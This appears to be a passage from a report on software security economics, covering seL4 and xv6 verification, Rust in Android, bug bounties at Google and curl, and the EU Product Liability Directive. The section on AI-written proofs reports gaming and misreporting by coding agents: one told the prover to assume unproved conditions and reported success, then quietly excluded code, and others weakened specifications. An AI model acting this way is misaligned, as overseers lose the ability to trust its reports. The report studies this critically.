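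Finally, an organisation can have money and a strong interest in security without giving its staff a reason to work on it. In 2002 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told all its employees to put fixing security problems ahead of adding features when they had to choose. The review board found that the company had since moved away from this. It advised Microsoft to hold senior managers accountable for security reforms and to consider delaying new features until it had made substantial security improvements. An engineer who wins promotion by launching a feature, and gets no credit for retiring an old key, has little reason to retire it.

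### Comparisons with the same attacker

Better evidence would come from comparing organisations that interest attackers equally but spend different amounts on security. If those that spend more suffer far fewer break-ins, money can buy security, and low spending is a large part of the problem. If they suffer nearly as many, that supports the view that security is hard. Comparing budgets with break-ins across all organisations doesn't work, because those that expect more attacks usually spend more, which could make spending look useless or even harmful. Researchers could avoid this by having one team attack many consenting organisations, with the same tools and number of hours for each, and publishing the failures as well as the successes. AI agents should make such a test much cheaper.

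The Microsoft review is a rough comparison of this kind, since the same hackers were interested in several large providers. It favours the incentive explanation, but the board compared the providers' safeguards, not how often attackers got past them. The hackers may have tried Microsoft more often than Google since 2009, or they may have broken into a competitor's systems without anyone noticing.

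Cathedral's test holds the attacker constant more strictly. If Anthropic's account is right, the same team failed for days against software that Anthropic had written, then got in through software that Anthropic had bought in less than 12 hours. We would expect this if companies take more care when they bear the loss themselves. But it was a single test, and Anthropic's engineers may be better at security than its suppliers'. The bought software may also have been more exposed to the internet.

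Smart contracts could provide many more comparisons, because the code, the funds and most of the thefts are public. Researchers could compare protocols that hold similar amounts of money, which should attract similar interest from attackers, and check whether the ones that paid for more auditing lost a smaller share of their funds. They would have to count only audits of the code in use, probably far fewer than eleven for Balancer. They would also have to allow for complexity, since developers may buy more audits when they know their code is complicated and risky.

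## seL4 and Android: safer ways to build software and why they spread slowly

Most software makers look for flaws in code they have already written. Two other methods prevent whole kinds of flaw before anyone runs the program. Developers can prove mathematically that a program does what its specification says, as they did for a small operating system kernel called seL4. Or they can write it in a language that stops programs from misusing memory, as Google now does for much of Android. Both methods work but have spread slowly. Technical problems explain some of the delay. Incentives also created part of the difficulty, because vendors made commercial choices years ago that left them with systems where these methods are expensive to apply.

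### A kernel with a proof

An operating system's kernel runs with unlimited access to the hardware, so a flaw in it can undermine every program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers moved everything they could out of the kernel, including the file system and device drivers. That left 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the C code always follows a specification of what each request to the kernel should do. For example, the specification might say that a request to raise a task's priority changes that priority and nothing else. The C code has to do more, such as moving the task from one list in memory to another. The proof uses a relation R, which holds when a state σ of the specification matches a state s of the C program. It shows for every step that

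if R(σ, s) holds and the C code can go from s to s′, then the specification can go from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

If the C code and the specification match at the start, they therefore match after every step. The C code never does anything the specification forbids, even if a malicious program sends the requests. For instance, an overlong input can't overwrite the kernel's memory. A program called Isabelle checks every step of the argument.

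Most of the effort went into invariants, facts that must be true before and after every request. One is that in a list whose items link both forwards and backwards, each backward link leads to the right item. The team proved more than 150 invariants and had to check each one against all the code, because any part of the kernel might break it.

This is consistent with Rice's theorem, which only rules out a single checker that works for every program. Klein and colleagues needed a proof about one program, and they made the proof easier by avoiding some features of C and keeping interruptions to the kernel rare. They even proved that every request to the kernel finishes, although no checker can settle that question for all programs.

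The work also showed how much ordinary testing misses. Before the team began the main proof about the C code, student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects. The proof uncovered another 144. Many were simple mistakes, such as typos, that could still crash the kernel or let an attacker in.

### What the proof cost

The seL4 proof was 200,000 lines long. It covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C and left out the 1,200 that start the machine, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took 20 person-years, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and 9 went into tools that other projects could reuse.

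If a person-year cost $200,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, the proof cost about $290 for each line of code it covered, or $530 including the tools. Writing the code cost about $50 a line. But Klein and colleagues quote a rule of thumb of $10,000 a line for certifying software to a high security level by conventional methods, which give less assurance. They expected a second kernel to take 8 person-years including its proof, about twice the estimate for writing a similar kernel in the usual way. A proof could therefore save money for a maker of military equipment that needed certification anyway, but for an ordinary vendor it would roughly double the cost of a component that customers couldn't see.

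Changing a verified program was also a lot of work. One new feature altered less than 5% of seL4's code but broke so many invariants that repairing the proof took about a person-year.

Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A vendor that lets its specification grow tenfold would therefore need a hundred times the effort to verify it. Heiser puts a conventional kernel at about a thousand times the size of a microkernel. If its specification were also a thousand times as long, the proof would take a million times the effort, or 11 million person-years. Splitting the kernel into a thousand parts and verifying each separately would cut that to 11,000 person-years. Heiser calls this sort of saving highly optimistic, because the separate specifications would almost certainly be longer in total.

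### What the proof leaves out

The original proof assumed that the hardware, the assembly code and the compiler were correct. An automatic tool now checks the compiler's output for seL4, at moderate optimisation levels, so the seL4 Foundation no longer counts the compiler's correctness as an assumption. The proof still covers only the kernel running on a single processor core, although most phones and computers have several.

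Even a correct processor can leak secrets through timing. Processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. A spying program can fill the cache with its own data, let another program run, and then time how long its data takes to read back. A slow read means the other program pushed that data out, and this reveals which part of memory it was using. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) illustrates this attack, and Sison's group is working on a proof that seL4 can prevent it.

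The specification may also be wrong. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say they proved only that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the specification is a third as long as the code and easier to reason about. Researchers have since proved that the specification enforces some of the properties people want. The seL4 Foundation reports that in 2026 the company Proofcraft finished a proof for 64-bit Arm processors that programs on seL4 can't learn information without authorisation.

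seL4's proof doesn't cover the programs that run on it. If an attacker takes over a mail program, seL4 can keep the attacker out of the rest of the machine, but the attacker still has access to the mail. A verified kernel would not have corrected Balancer's rounding error or made Microsoft retire its old signing key.

### Proofs written by AI

AI has recently made proofs about software much easier to produce. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) reported that a small model had proved 52% of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. The best earlier result was 27%, on a different selection of theorems. People had already stated these theorems and proved the lemmas around them, so the model did only part of a verifier's job. *RAIN* (2026) reported that by October, general-purpose coding agents were doing very well on another set of theorems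 about software.

Two MIT researchers, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), went much further in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. They had Claude agents verify all of xv6, a kernel that universities use for teaching and that wasn't designed with verification in mind. The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus rented computers. The table assumes that both researchers worked on it every day and uses the same cost of $200,000 per person-year.

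| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel code covered | 7,500 lines | 6,657 lines |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Work on the proof, including tools | 20 person-years | at most 0.56 person-years |
| Cost per line of kernel code | $530 | about $17 |

That makes the xv6 proof about thirty times cheaper, although the two projects proved different things. The xv6 proof covers several processor cores, the start-up code and the exact bytes the machine runs. But it doesn't show that one program can't obtain another's secret data, or that the system will ever respond. The researchers are leading experts on operating systems, and they typed 160,000 words of instructions to the agents.

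Changes became faster too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the proof 26 times for new versions of xv6, and an agent typically needed 35 minutes. Most of the updates were mechanical, but the longest, which added a check to the code, took 12 hours.

A second project found a similar saving. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write and verify encryption and networking software. One component took about six hours of supervision, while comparable work had taken a junior developer six weeks. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving but warns that this comes from a single comparison. For most of the software, the agents proved only that it would not fail in certain ways while running, such as by reading outside its memory.

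Agents also cheated when a check allowed it. When Philipp's agent couldn't prove some conditions, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded some code from the proof instead. Early in the xv6 project, agents often changed a function's specification to make the proof easier. Late in the project, the researchers learned that their theorem about recovering from a power cut was empty, because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full.

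A proof checker can't catch a wrong specification. Philipp's agent put two fields in the wrong order while deriving the keys for a secure connection. The program passed every proof because nobody had specified the order, and the mistake appeared only when the program tried to connect to someone else's software. People therefore still have to read the statements the agents have proved. For xv6's main theorem, they have to read more than 4,600 lines of definitions and about 21,000 lines describing the processor.

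The cost depends heavily on the model. *Vero* (2026) tested agents on verifying whole collections of code. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting completed 27 tasks, at $106 per completed task including failed attempts, while Claude Sonnet 5 completed two. Still, agents have removed much of the labour that made seL4's proof expensive. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) argues that this labour, more than any limit in the theory, has kept verified software out of everyday engineering.

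### Memory errors in Android

Memory safety is a property of programming languages that stops programs from reading or writing memory they should not touch. C and C++ leave that to the programmer. The overlong name in the first section is one kind of memory error. Another happens when a program keeps using memory it has already given up:

1. A messaging program sets aside a block of memory for a contact. The block includes the address of the instructions to run when the user taps the contact's name.
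2. The user deletes the contact, and the program releases the block for other uses. But the part of the program that draws the screen still has a note of where the block was.
3. A picture arrives from an attacker, and the program stores it in the same block. The attacker has chosen the picture's data so that a new address sits where the old one was.
4. The user taps the name before the screen updates. The program looks up the address and runs the attacker's instructions.

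Rust, a newer language, is meant to prevent this without giving up the close control over hardware that an operating system needs. Every piece of data has one owner, and the compiler rejects a program that might use the data after the owner has released it. Rust also checks lengths, so the overlong name would stop the program instead of overwriting the data next to it.

The Android team began moving new work to memory-safe languages around 2019, when memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. Google (2024) reports that this share fell to 24% in 2024, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it was below 20% in 2025.

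A share can fall just because people find more flaws of other kinds, so the counts matter too. The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. Google projected 36 for 2024. Together with the shares, the 2019 count and Google's projection imply totals of about 290 vulnerabilities in 2019 and 150 in 2024. Memory errors account for the entire fall, because other flaws rose from about 70 to about 114.

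Vander Stoep also reports that Google has found one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ over the years. One flaw is very little evidence. But if Rust's true rate were one per million lines, Google would have had only a 4% chance of finding one flaw or none, so the difference is probably at least a thousandfold. People have had less time to search the Rust code, which makes it look safer than it is, but hardly by a factor of a thousand.

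Rust lets programmers turn off some of its protections in marked sections, which make up about 4% of Android's Rust code. If those roughly 200,000 lines were as faulty as C code, they would contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities.

Rust also seems to save work. Google's developers withdrew medium and large changes about a quarter as often in Rust as in C++, and spent about 25% less time reviewing the Rust changes. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers, but the teams decided which code to write in Rust and may have picked easier tasks.

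### Why changing only new code works

Android still contains more unsafe code than safe code, and Google has not tried to rewrite it all. The number of memory flaws fell anyway, because most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. People have already searched the older code and removed many of its flaws.

If flaws last λ years on average before someone removes them, the fraction of a batch that remains after t years is e^(−t/λ). In Android and in Chromium, the basis of the Chrome browser, λ is about 2.5 years, so about 13.5% of flaws remain after five years. New code therefore has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. With lifetimes from a study of other projects, the factor is 3.4.

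Suppose programmers add 400 flaws a year, and each flaw lasts 2.5 years on average before someone removes it. The total settles at 1,000, because at that level people also remove 400 a year. More searching would lower the total, but programmers would keep adding new flaws. If they write all new code in a safe language, the total falls to about 135 after five years, even if nobody rewrites the old code.

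The formula counts only flaws that people eventually find. The AI searches of Firefox showed that old code can contain many more flaws than people have found. If AI finds many such flaws in Android, the old code was less safe than Google thought. But a company that has stopped adding memory errors needs to fix the old ones only once.

### How platforms become hard to secure

Both methods work best on systems that are small or new, but most of the important ones are large and old. Anderson gave an economic reason for this in 2001.

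The owner of a platform has to please application developers, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson thought the PC beat the Mac partly because developers found it easier to work with. The owner therefore benefits from shipping a permissive system and leaving users to deal with the resulting security problems. Once customers have bought applications and learned to use them, they are unlikely to leave over security.

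By then, a correction takes a lot of work. If a new rule required applications to get permission before reading each other's files, and each application needed a week's work to comply, the change would take about one person-year for 50 applications and about a thousand for 50,000. Any application whose maker had gone out of business would stop working. Adding the rule takes the least work at the start, but that is also when the owner most needs to avoid annoying developers. In Gordon and Loeb's model, an early commercial choice has lowered *a*, the amount of security that later spending buys.

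This is why Anderson doubted that vendors would soon shrink the security-critical part of a system, or trusted core, enough for people to fully test or verify it. A small core does less for applications, so their developers have to do more themselves.

seL4's history mostly fits his prediction. According to Heiser, the kernel is hard to use because it comes without a file system, networking or drivers. Building a good system on it takes rare expertise, and most of the successful projects either worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several graduates from their university. It now runs in military aircraft and in electric cars made by NIO, but most computers still use far larger kernels.

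In an early attempt to verify a kernel, in the 1970s, the simplifications needed for the proof made it ten times slower. seL4 overcame this problem in 2009, running about as fast as the best kernels of its type. It has spread slowly since then, more because of a lack of software and expertise, which money could have supplied, than because of its speed.

Nobody had much reason to supply that money. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) describe a deadlock in which companies won't invest in better tools without a market, the market won't grow until regulators require verification, and regulators won't require it until the tools are better. One speaker, Martin Dehnel-Wild of the seL4 company Kry10, blamed the field itself for overpromising and making tools that are painful to use.

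A draft European standard for operating systems nearly made matters worse by giving no credit for a proof. The maker of a verified system would still have had to produce weaker evidence, such as results from a tool that scans for memory errors. June Andronick, who heads the seL4 Foundation, proposed three additions that recognise formal verification. The drafters have accepted them, but the text is not yet final.

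Rust spread more easily inside Android, and Anderson's argument suggests why. Most application developers write in Java or Kotlin, so Google could adopt Rust for the system underneath without making their work harder. Although no law made Google pay for break-ins, it bore some of the cost of the old method, and it says it changed because memory flaws were becoming more expensive and complicated to manage.

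### Complexity that buyers want

Incentives can't explain all of this. Rust does nothing about many kinds of flaw, and most of Android's remaining vulnerabilities are not memory errors. Replacing old code takes a lot of work even when a vendor wants to do it, which is why Firefox still contains C++. People also want phones and browsers that do many things, so a secure phone that could only make calls would not sell, even to buyers who understood the risks.

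To separate the two explanations, we can ask what buyers would choose if they could see the risk. Suppose a feature is worth $20 to a buyer and adds $5 to the expected losses from break-ins. An informed buyer would still want it, which supports the difficulty explanation, because the added risk comes with making the product more useful. If the feature is worth $2, the buyer accepts it only because they can't see the $5 in expected losses. Vendors can then sell complexity that informed customers would refuse, which supports the incentive explanation. If the losses fall on strangers, even an informed buyer may choose the feature.

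Nobody has measured how much of the complexity in real software is of each kind, but single-purpose machines probably contain a lot that their buyers don't need. Heiser describes a design for a shop's payment terminal built on seL4 and LionsOS, a simple operating system from his university. Most of the parts have fewer than 500 lines of code. A second-year student wrote the LionsOS driver for one network chip in 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same chip has 4,775. LionsOS can be this simple because its designers fix in advance how each machine will share its memory and processor time. That suits a payment terminal, whose job rarely changes, much better than a laptop.

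Even a terminal's buyer might knowingly choose one that runs a larger system. A manufacturer that uses Linux gets drivers for thousands of devices without writing them, so it can charge less. Cheaper proofs and ready-made systems such as LionsOS should shrink that saving. If verified terminals and routers then become common without new laws, the cost of building them was the main obstacle. If manufacturers still don't adopt verified systems when they cost about the same, the more likely obstacle is that buyers can't tell what they would be getting.

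## Google's bug bounty and curl's: what paying for security buys

A company that can't afford to rewrite its software can still offer a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The browser company Netscape had one as early as 1995. Google and other large companies now run their own, while many smaller organisations use HackerOne, which hosts bounties for others. A company can change its rewards quickly while its software stays much the same, so bounties are close to a direct test of what paying for security buys.

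### From report to payment

Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), who work at Google, describe how the company handles bug reports in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*. Anyone can report a flaw, and Google's engineers check whether it is real, how much harm it could do and whether they already know about it. Most reports fail at this stage. The rest go to the team responsible for the product, and reviewers set a payment using a public table. They pay more for a good report and less if the attack would work only in unusual conditions. In 2023 Google paid 632 people in 68 countries.

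Instead of reporting a flaw to the software's maker, finders can keep quiet, use it to attack someone, or sell it to a broker, who resells exploits, often to governments. A bounty should get more people to search for flaws and persuade those who find one to tell the maker instead of an attacker. Researchers have measured the first effect much better than the second.

### Google's higher rewards

Google's bug bounty rewards had hardly changed since 2013 when, in July 2024, the company raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive services from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards for flaws in the least sensitive services stayed the same.

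Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it, and also looked at two other Google programmes that kept their old rewards. They ended the study in December 2024 because AI tools and higher rewards at other companies make later figures hard to interpret. For each kind of report they calculated an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of reports divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 1 means reports rise by the same percentage as pay.

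| Vulnerabilities reported to Google | Per month before | Per month after | Average payment before | Average payment after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 | 0.24 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 | 1.34 |

The response was strongest in the most sensitive services, where the elasticity was 7.24. Reports there rose by three a month, apparently from about one every three months. The estimate is rough because there were so few reports, and the true elasticity could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 32. But a test for a sudden jump in July 2024 found one in these services, though no clear jump for all vulnerabilities together. Reports to the two unchanged programmes also rose, by 11%.

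These figures support the incentive explanation, at least for the worst flaws. Google's monthly payments rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, an increase of roughly $11,000 for each extra vulnerability, which Google could easily have afforded years earlier. Some serious flaws had probably stayed in its products because it paid outsiders too little to look for them. Wang and colleagues can't say, though, how many of those flaws Google's own engineers would have found anyway.

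With the higher rewards, people who had taken part before found a larger share of the most valuable flaws. The rewards did not bring in more newcomers, but a small group of newcomers was unusually productive. Wang and colleagues think there are two kinds of participant. Some people come across a flaw while using a Google product, and a bigger reward hardly affects how many flaws they report. Others hunt for flaws for a living and go where the pay is best. Few of the productive newcomers had come from Google's other programmes, so some may have left other companies' bounties. If so, part of what Google gained was work that would otherwise have protected users of other software.

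### How much one hunter can find

Paying the same people more has limits. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) analysed 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne, with data up to February 2016. The chance of a hunter making a kth find in a programme fell in proportion to k^(−1.85), while the hunter's total reward up to that point rose in proportion to k^1.40. The expected payoff is the product of the two, so it falls in proportion to k^(−0.45).

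By the tenth find, the total reward is 25 times as large as for the first, but the chance of getting that far is 71 times smaller, so the expected payoff is only about a third of what it was at the start. Across all 35 programmes taken together, the chance falls more slowly than the reward rises, so hunters do better by moving to a new programme than by staying with an old one.

Maillart and colleagues explain this by saying that each hunter has particular skills and habits, and so finds some flaws and misses others. They advise companies to recruit new hunters rather than try to keep those who have done well. Programmes with twice as many hunters had slightly more than twice as many finds. But popular programmes may also have more code to search, so we can't conclude that each additional hunter would find as much as the last.

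Weekly finds also fell, to about a fifth of their initial level a year after a programme opened. That looks like the slowdown Ozment and Schechter found in OpenBSD and might mean that flaws were running out, but hunters were also leaving. Each new programme on the platform reduced an existing programme's reports by a little over one in the month the new one opened.

### What the price of an exploit shows

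Brokers tend to offer far more than bounty programs do, often by orders of magnitude, though Wang and colleagues add that brokers want a much narrower range of flaws. Google can't compete with them on money alone. Some bug hunters presumably prefer to sell to the software's maker anyway, because dealing with brokers is risky or because they don't want to help attackers. The hunters who responded to Google's higher rewards may all be people who would never have sold to a broker. Wang and colleagues know of no research on how readily hunters switch between buyers.

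Brokers' prices for exploits can rise because products have become harder to break or because demand has grown. Suppose an expert's time costs $25,000 a month, a phone exploit takes six months, and half of all attempts succeed. A seller then needs $300,000 per exploit to break even. If better security cuts the success rate to a quarter, the price has to double. But the price could also double because a second government has started bidding, even if the phone is no safer. The number of exploits sold should fall if security improved and rise if demand grew, but brokers have little reason to publish that number.

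Bounty prices are no better as a measure, because companies set them for their own reasons. Google's higher rewards in July 2024 did not mean that its services had become three times harder to attack. Two years later, GitHub, which hosts software projects, cut its public rewards by at least half to reduce the number of poor reports, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical flaw now earns $10,000 instead of $20,000 to $30,000 or more, while hunters whom GitHub invites can earn at least $30,000. If Google's experience is a guide, the invited hunters are the most likely to respond to money.

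The price a seller accepts for a flaw is evidence of how secure a product is. If brokers can reliably buy a way into a phone for $1 million, the phone is not secure against anyone with $1 million to spend. Ozment, who worked on the OpenBSD study, proposed measuring this with a bounty that starts low and rises steadily until somebody reports a flaw. If it starts at $10,000 and rises by $1,000 a day, a report after 90 days means that someone was willing to sell for $100,000. If the bounty then restarts at $10,000 and the next report takes 190 days, the price has reached $200,000, and finding a flaw has probably become harder, if about as many people were looking.

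### Whether hunters find the flaws that attackers use

Paying for a flaw protects users only if an attacker would otherwise have found it. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) therefore measured how often two people independently find the same flaw, using 25,358 valid reports about Chromium and 6,066 about Firefox, up to September 2022. In released versions, a second person reported 8.6% of Chromium's vulnerabilities and 9.3% of Firefox's. Two earlier studies with much less data had found rates between about 5% and 8%.

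Those percentages cover only a short time, since nobody can rediscover a flaw after it is repaired. Flaws in released versions of Chromium took 81 days to repair on average. If people kept rediscovering them at the same pace, they would rediscover a third of them within a year. But most rediscoveries came in the first few days after the first report. Atefi and colleagues conclude that only a limited number of flaws are easy to find, and that the others may stay hidden for a long time.

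The flaws that governments buy are probably of the second kind. The zero-days in the RAND study lasted 6.9 years on average. If they disappeared at a steady rate, about 13% would go each year from all causes. A buyer with ten exploits would still have eight or nine a year later, so a bounty would shrink such a collection very slowly. AI has probably increased the overlap since then. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, mentions duplicate reports from people who run the same tools, though nobody seems to have published a new rate.

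Atefi and colleagues also compared the flaws that bounty hunters report with those that attackers use. They could identify only 37 vulnerabilities in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that attackers had exploited. All 37 in Chromium affected released versions, compared with 79% of the flaws that outsiders reported. Of the exploited Chromium flaws, 71% were of high severity, compared with 45% of those outsiders reported. The part of Firefox that attackers exploited most often rarely appeared in hunters' reports. Companies could adjust their rewards to favor the kinds of flaws that attackers exploit, but 55 flaws is a small sample, and it includes only attacks that somebody noticed.

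None of these studies shows that bounties reduced the number of attacks. The closest evidence comes from Chromium, where 1,297 outsiders reported flaws in released versions and only 198 reported flaws in versions still under development. Flaws in released versions stayed open more than six times as long, yet people rediscovered them only twice as often. The easiest flaws had apparently been removed before release, which makes it harder for attackers to find one. But Google's own testing may be the main reason for that.

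A direct test would count exploited flaws before and after a company raised its rewards, and compare the change with similar products whose rewards stayed the same. But Chromium had only 37 exploited flaws in 14 years, fewer than three a year, so even if a bounty halved that rate, the drop would be hard to distinguish from luck for many years.

### curl after the money stopped

curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and much else. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, opened a bounty on HackerOne in April 2019. The rewards came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies pay into. By January 2026 hunters had earned more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's blog, in daniel.haxx.se's *The pressure*.

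For years, more than 15% of the reports to curl had described a real vulnerability. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, mostly because people were sending in false reports written by AI. One described a crash in a function that didn't exist. In September 2025 curl had seven people to handle the reports. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, writes that assessing a report usually took several of them anywhere from hours to days.

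This was an externality, and the bounty had made it worse. A confirmed flaw earned about $1,150 on average, so a 1% chance of a reward was worth more than $11 to someone who could produce a report in a minute. The maintainers bore the cost of checking it. If each check took $300 worth of their time, finding one real flaw would cost them $2,000 when 15% of reports were real and $6,000 when 5% were. But the reward can't be the whole explanation, because HackerOne's figures showed no such rise at other open-source projects that paid.

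Stenberg ended the bounty on 31 January to remove the incentive for made-up reports. Far fewer reports arrived at first. From March they came at about twice the 2025 rate, but now 15% to 16% were real vulnerabilities, according to *Approaching zero bugs?* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied "we changed nothing, the tooling changed" when someone asked what curl had done.

People kept sending reports without any reward. By October, curl had received hundreds in the last few months, all of them involving AI, according to Stenberg (2026) in *ignore the slop*. The release of 14 October fixed 22 vulnerabilities. One was the first since 2023 that the project had rated high severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Engineers at one company, Aisle, used AI tools to find 35 vulnerabilities in about a year, according to Stenberg (2026) in *A curl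 audit by Aisle*. The bounty had uncovered 87 in almost seven years.

So curl stopped paying for vulnerabilities, and people reported more of them. The effort of searching had evidently been a bigger obstacle than the lack of pay. That doesn't contradict the Google study, which ended before the new AI tools arrived. People search when they expect the gain to justify the effort. Google increased the gain, and AI later reduced the effort. Finding a flaw in curl is also good advertising for a security company's product. A little-known project offers no such publicity, so it may still need to pay.

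### Who pays for repair

More reports help only if someone can deal with them. At one point in October, curl received about ten a day, according to Stenberg's (2026) newsletter. The project then began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that outsiders could help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit these flaws, but says the maintainers were too overloaded to continue as before.

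In November curl received 45 reports in one email from a free scanning service that Anthropic runs. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl's maintainers confirmed five as low-severity vulnerabilities. Of the rest, 36 were ordinary bugs and three weren't bugs. The last report proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to write the fix. Two weeks later, 11 of the bugs were still open.

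In Stenberg's experience, fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick, but deciding whether a report describes a vulnerability, and how serious it is, takes much longer. A bounty pays the finder but not the people who assess the reports. Some companies buy support contracts that let a few of curl's developers work on it full time, and Stenberg would like more of the companies that depend on curl to do the same.

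The fund behind curl's bounty, the Internet Bug Bounty, had the same imbalance. It had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, 80% of it for discoveries and 20% for repairs, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. In spring 2026 HackerOne, which runs the fund, stopped accepting new submissions and said that AI had changed the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them. This forced Node.js to stop paying rewards, because its volunteers have no separate budget for them, according to the project's *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

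### Rewarding programmers for secure code

Companies could also pay their programmers to write fewer flaws. Rass, Pinzger and colleagues (2026), in *Security Incentivization*, tried this with 84 students at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria, working in 14 teams that each built a multiplayer game with an Android app and a server program. Every student could earn up to 20 bonus points on top of 200, enough to raise their mark by a full grade. The bonus rewarded six teams for general code quality and the other eight for reducing the number of security issues that three automatic scanners found per line of code.

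The course had three stages, and the bonus was available in the last two. For the security teams it depended on the ratio

ΔQ = issues per line now / issues per line at the end of the previous stage.

A team received 10 × (1 − ΔQ) points for the stage, or nothing if ΔQ was 1 or more. Halving the density of issues earned five points.

The security teams had a median of about 5 issues per 100 lines, and the other teams about 8. The difference was statistically significant in the simplest comparison, but not after Rass and colleagues adjusted for whether the code was an app or a server program. The gap also appeared before anyone could earn a bonus. At the end of the first stage, the security teams' server programs already had about a third as many issues as the other teams'. The security teams may have started working on security early because they knew the bonus was coming. But students had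 chosen their own class times, and most of the instructors taught only one kind of team, so the groups may have differed from the start.

Rass and colleagues also misread the change over time as evidence for the bonus. In the server programs, the average ΔQ was 4.9 for the security teams and 2.7 for the others. They take the higher figure as a sign of greater effort, but a ratio above 1 means the density of issues went up. The difference was not statistically significant, so it isn't good evidence against the bonus either.

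The formula rewarded only reductions in issues, so a team that went from ten issues per 100 lines to five earned five points, while a team that had one issue per 100 lines throughout earned nothing. Students could have earned points by writing careless code and cleaning it up later, though Rass and colleagues saw no obvious sign of this. The scanners' counts were also a poor measure of what an attacker could exploit. In two projects from an earlier trial, about 80% of the issues came from a tool that mainly checks general code quality, so a company that paid its programmers by such a count might get tidier code without reducing break-ins.

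## The EU Product Liability Directive: who pays for a fault nobody could find or fix

From 9 December 2026, companies that sell software in the European Union will have to pay for some of the harm it causes, under Directive 2024/2853 on liability for defective products. Liability is strict, meaning that victims won't have to show that the company was careless. Companies should respond by making their software safer if bad incentives are why it is insecure. If the reason is instead that security is hard, some companies will pay for faults that nobody could have found or fixed, and it is less clear what good that would do.

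### What makes software defective

The new Directive replaces one from 1985, which lawmakers wrote with physical goods in mind. *Liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024) defines software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's own machine or over the internet, and counts an AI developer as a manufacturer. Free software that people develop outside any business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a product is liable for its defects. A carmaker that uses curl would have to pay for harm from a defect in curl, so it has a reason to help curl's maintainers.

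A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider what the public may expect, how people will foreseeably use the product, and whether it can learn new behaviour after its sale. A vulnerability can make a product defective, and the manufacturer doesn't owe less because a criminal exploited it. A manufacturer also can't make a dangerous product legally safe by listing its dangers in the instructions. But the existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect.

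Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard when only the manufacturer understands the product. Courts can therefore order the company to hand over evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. If proof would still be excessively difficult for technical reasons, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The preamble's example is having to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

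A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence fails if the defect lies in software under the manufacturer's control, or in the lack of an update needed for safety. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The Directive doesn't oblige anyone to issue them, but a company that leaves a dangerous vulnerability open may have to pay for the resulting damage. It isn't liable if it supplied an update that the owner failed to install. Most claims expire ten years after the product went on the market.

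### Faults that nobody could discover

The development-risk defence frees a producer from liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The 1985 Directive had a similar defence, and the EU's Court of Justice explained its limits in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997). Under the British version, the test was whether a producer of the same kind of product "might be expected" to have discovered the defect. The European Commission objected that this would excuse producers who were no worse than the rest of their industry.

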